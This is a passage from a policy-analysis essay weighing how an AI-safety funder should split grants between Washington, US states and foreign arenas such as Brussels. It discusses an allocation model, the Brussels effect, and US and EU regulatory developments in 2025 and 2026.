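How much to give abroad depends even more on the importance of the United States than on the other donors. Someone who puts that importance at 0.6 would give more than three times as much abroad as someone who puts it at 0.8. The post *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* argues that the EU's influence depends on how AI develops. European law can affect the most dangerous systems if companies that sell worldwide build them, but probably not if a secret military project does.

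In the model, if the funder spends 91 in Washington and 9 abroad because it wrongly believes that others give 15 abroad, the result is as bad as losing about 6% of all the money in both arenas. If it spent 99 and 1, the result would be as bad as losing 35%. A moderate tilt towards Washington is therefore a much less harmful mistake than near-total neglect of other arenas. Part of this difference comes from the logarithm, which treats an arena with no money as infinitely bad, an assumption nobody holds about every capital in the world.

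### What the model leaves out

If staff time is Coefficient Giving's main constraint, B should be measured in staff hours, which makes small foreign grants look worse.

Fixed costs change the answer too. If the funder divided a foreign budget of 9 equally among London, Brussels, Geneva and Beijing, each would get 2.25, which might not cover the cost of learning who matters there and finding a good grantee. Putting all 9 into Brussels, or spending nothing abroad, could be better than following the formula.

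The formula also assumes that more money always does some good. Muehlhauser worried that a successful policy could be harmful, and Leicht thinks both European regulation and a large influx of money in Washington could provoke a backlash. If additional grants in either arena became harmful, the funder should stop making them there, even with money left over.

The model's arenas are also independent of each other, whereas real laws affect companies and legislators elsewhere.

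### How laws spread between jurisdictions

The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of EU rules to become global standards. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* distinguishes a de jure version, in which other governments copy the EU's law, from a de facto version, in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because selling one product in all markets is simpler. *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes* reports that people familiar with the EU also give weight to its influence on international norms and its value as a testing ground.

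There is some evidence of the de facto version. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU, as Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reported. The foundation called the effect visible but "not yet broad-based". Citing a law is also easier than changing a product, and many of these companies must obey the Act anyway for their European sales. In response to earlier EU technology laws, some American companies made separate versions for Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

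Frontier AI companies and the rules for them may have influenced each other equally. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the safety measures in the draft Code of Practice had precedents in at least five companies' own documents. Such a code can stop a company from abandoning its promises, but it adds less to what careful companies already do.

CSIS attributes the similarity between American state laws and the EU's code to "coevolution", in which the same experts and companies contributed to both. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, a strict California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and soon afterwards chaired the code's working group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another working group and co-wrote California's report on frontier AI. Many civil society groups also worked on both, and some had the same philanthropic funders, whom CSIS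 does not name.

This makes the choice between Washington and Brussels less important, since a grant to a group that drafts good definitions can help in both. It also suggests that some of the influence runs from America to Europe. EU negotiators used the computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order as a benchmark, though they set their own at a tenth of that level.

American states can have a similar effect. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies and predicts that the state's rules will have global repercussions. A funder that concentrates on the United States could therefore still spend too much of its money in Washington and too little in the states.

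### How both cases fared in 2025 and 2026

Federal policy has shown that Washington is powerful, but also that a grant there may achieve little for a time. The Trump administration spent much of these two years trying to stop AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

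After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered requiring companies to do safety checks before releasing such models. The order it issued in June made the checks voluntary. People already in Washington had about two months to influence that decision, which is a good argument for funding them before a crisis. But an administration that rejects mandatory rules can also ignore good advice. The model's measure of an arena's importance should therefore include what a grant can change there as well as the government's power.

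The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for grants in Washington. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress but would need Republican votes in each to override a presidential veto. The original version of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding duties for AI developers in three areas, including outside audits. The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has proposed letting stronger state laws stand. A funder that had left Washington during the years of resistance would now have to rebuild its contacts just as Congress returned to AI policy.

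American states provided some of the insurance that might otherwise have had to come from abroad. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first American requirement for independent audits of developers' safety practices. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated and predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard nationwide. In November, governors of both parties asked Congress to preserve state authority over AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

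But Congress could still override these laws, and it cannot repeal the EU's. European law also covers more models. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations by companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above that computing threshold and about 15 more above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. This partly answers Leicht's doubt that the EU's rules added enough to SB 53 to justify the effort. The EU's code also covers more kinds of harm, though that matters less to a funder focused on catastrophe.

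The weakening of EU rules gives only limited support to the case for Washington, because the Digital Omnibus left the AI Act's duties for the most capable models in place. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* warns that the Omnibus narrows the Act and could damage its reputation as a global model. Such damage would make other governments less likely to copy the Act.

How useful those duties are depends on how well they are enforced. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, the code's success depends on whether the AI Office can implement it. The Commission has had its full powers over these models only since August 2026, too recently to test Leicht's prediction that it will give way when a rule becomes costly for an American developer.
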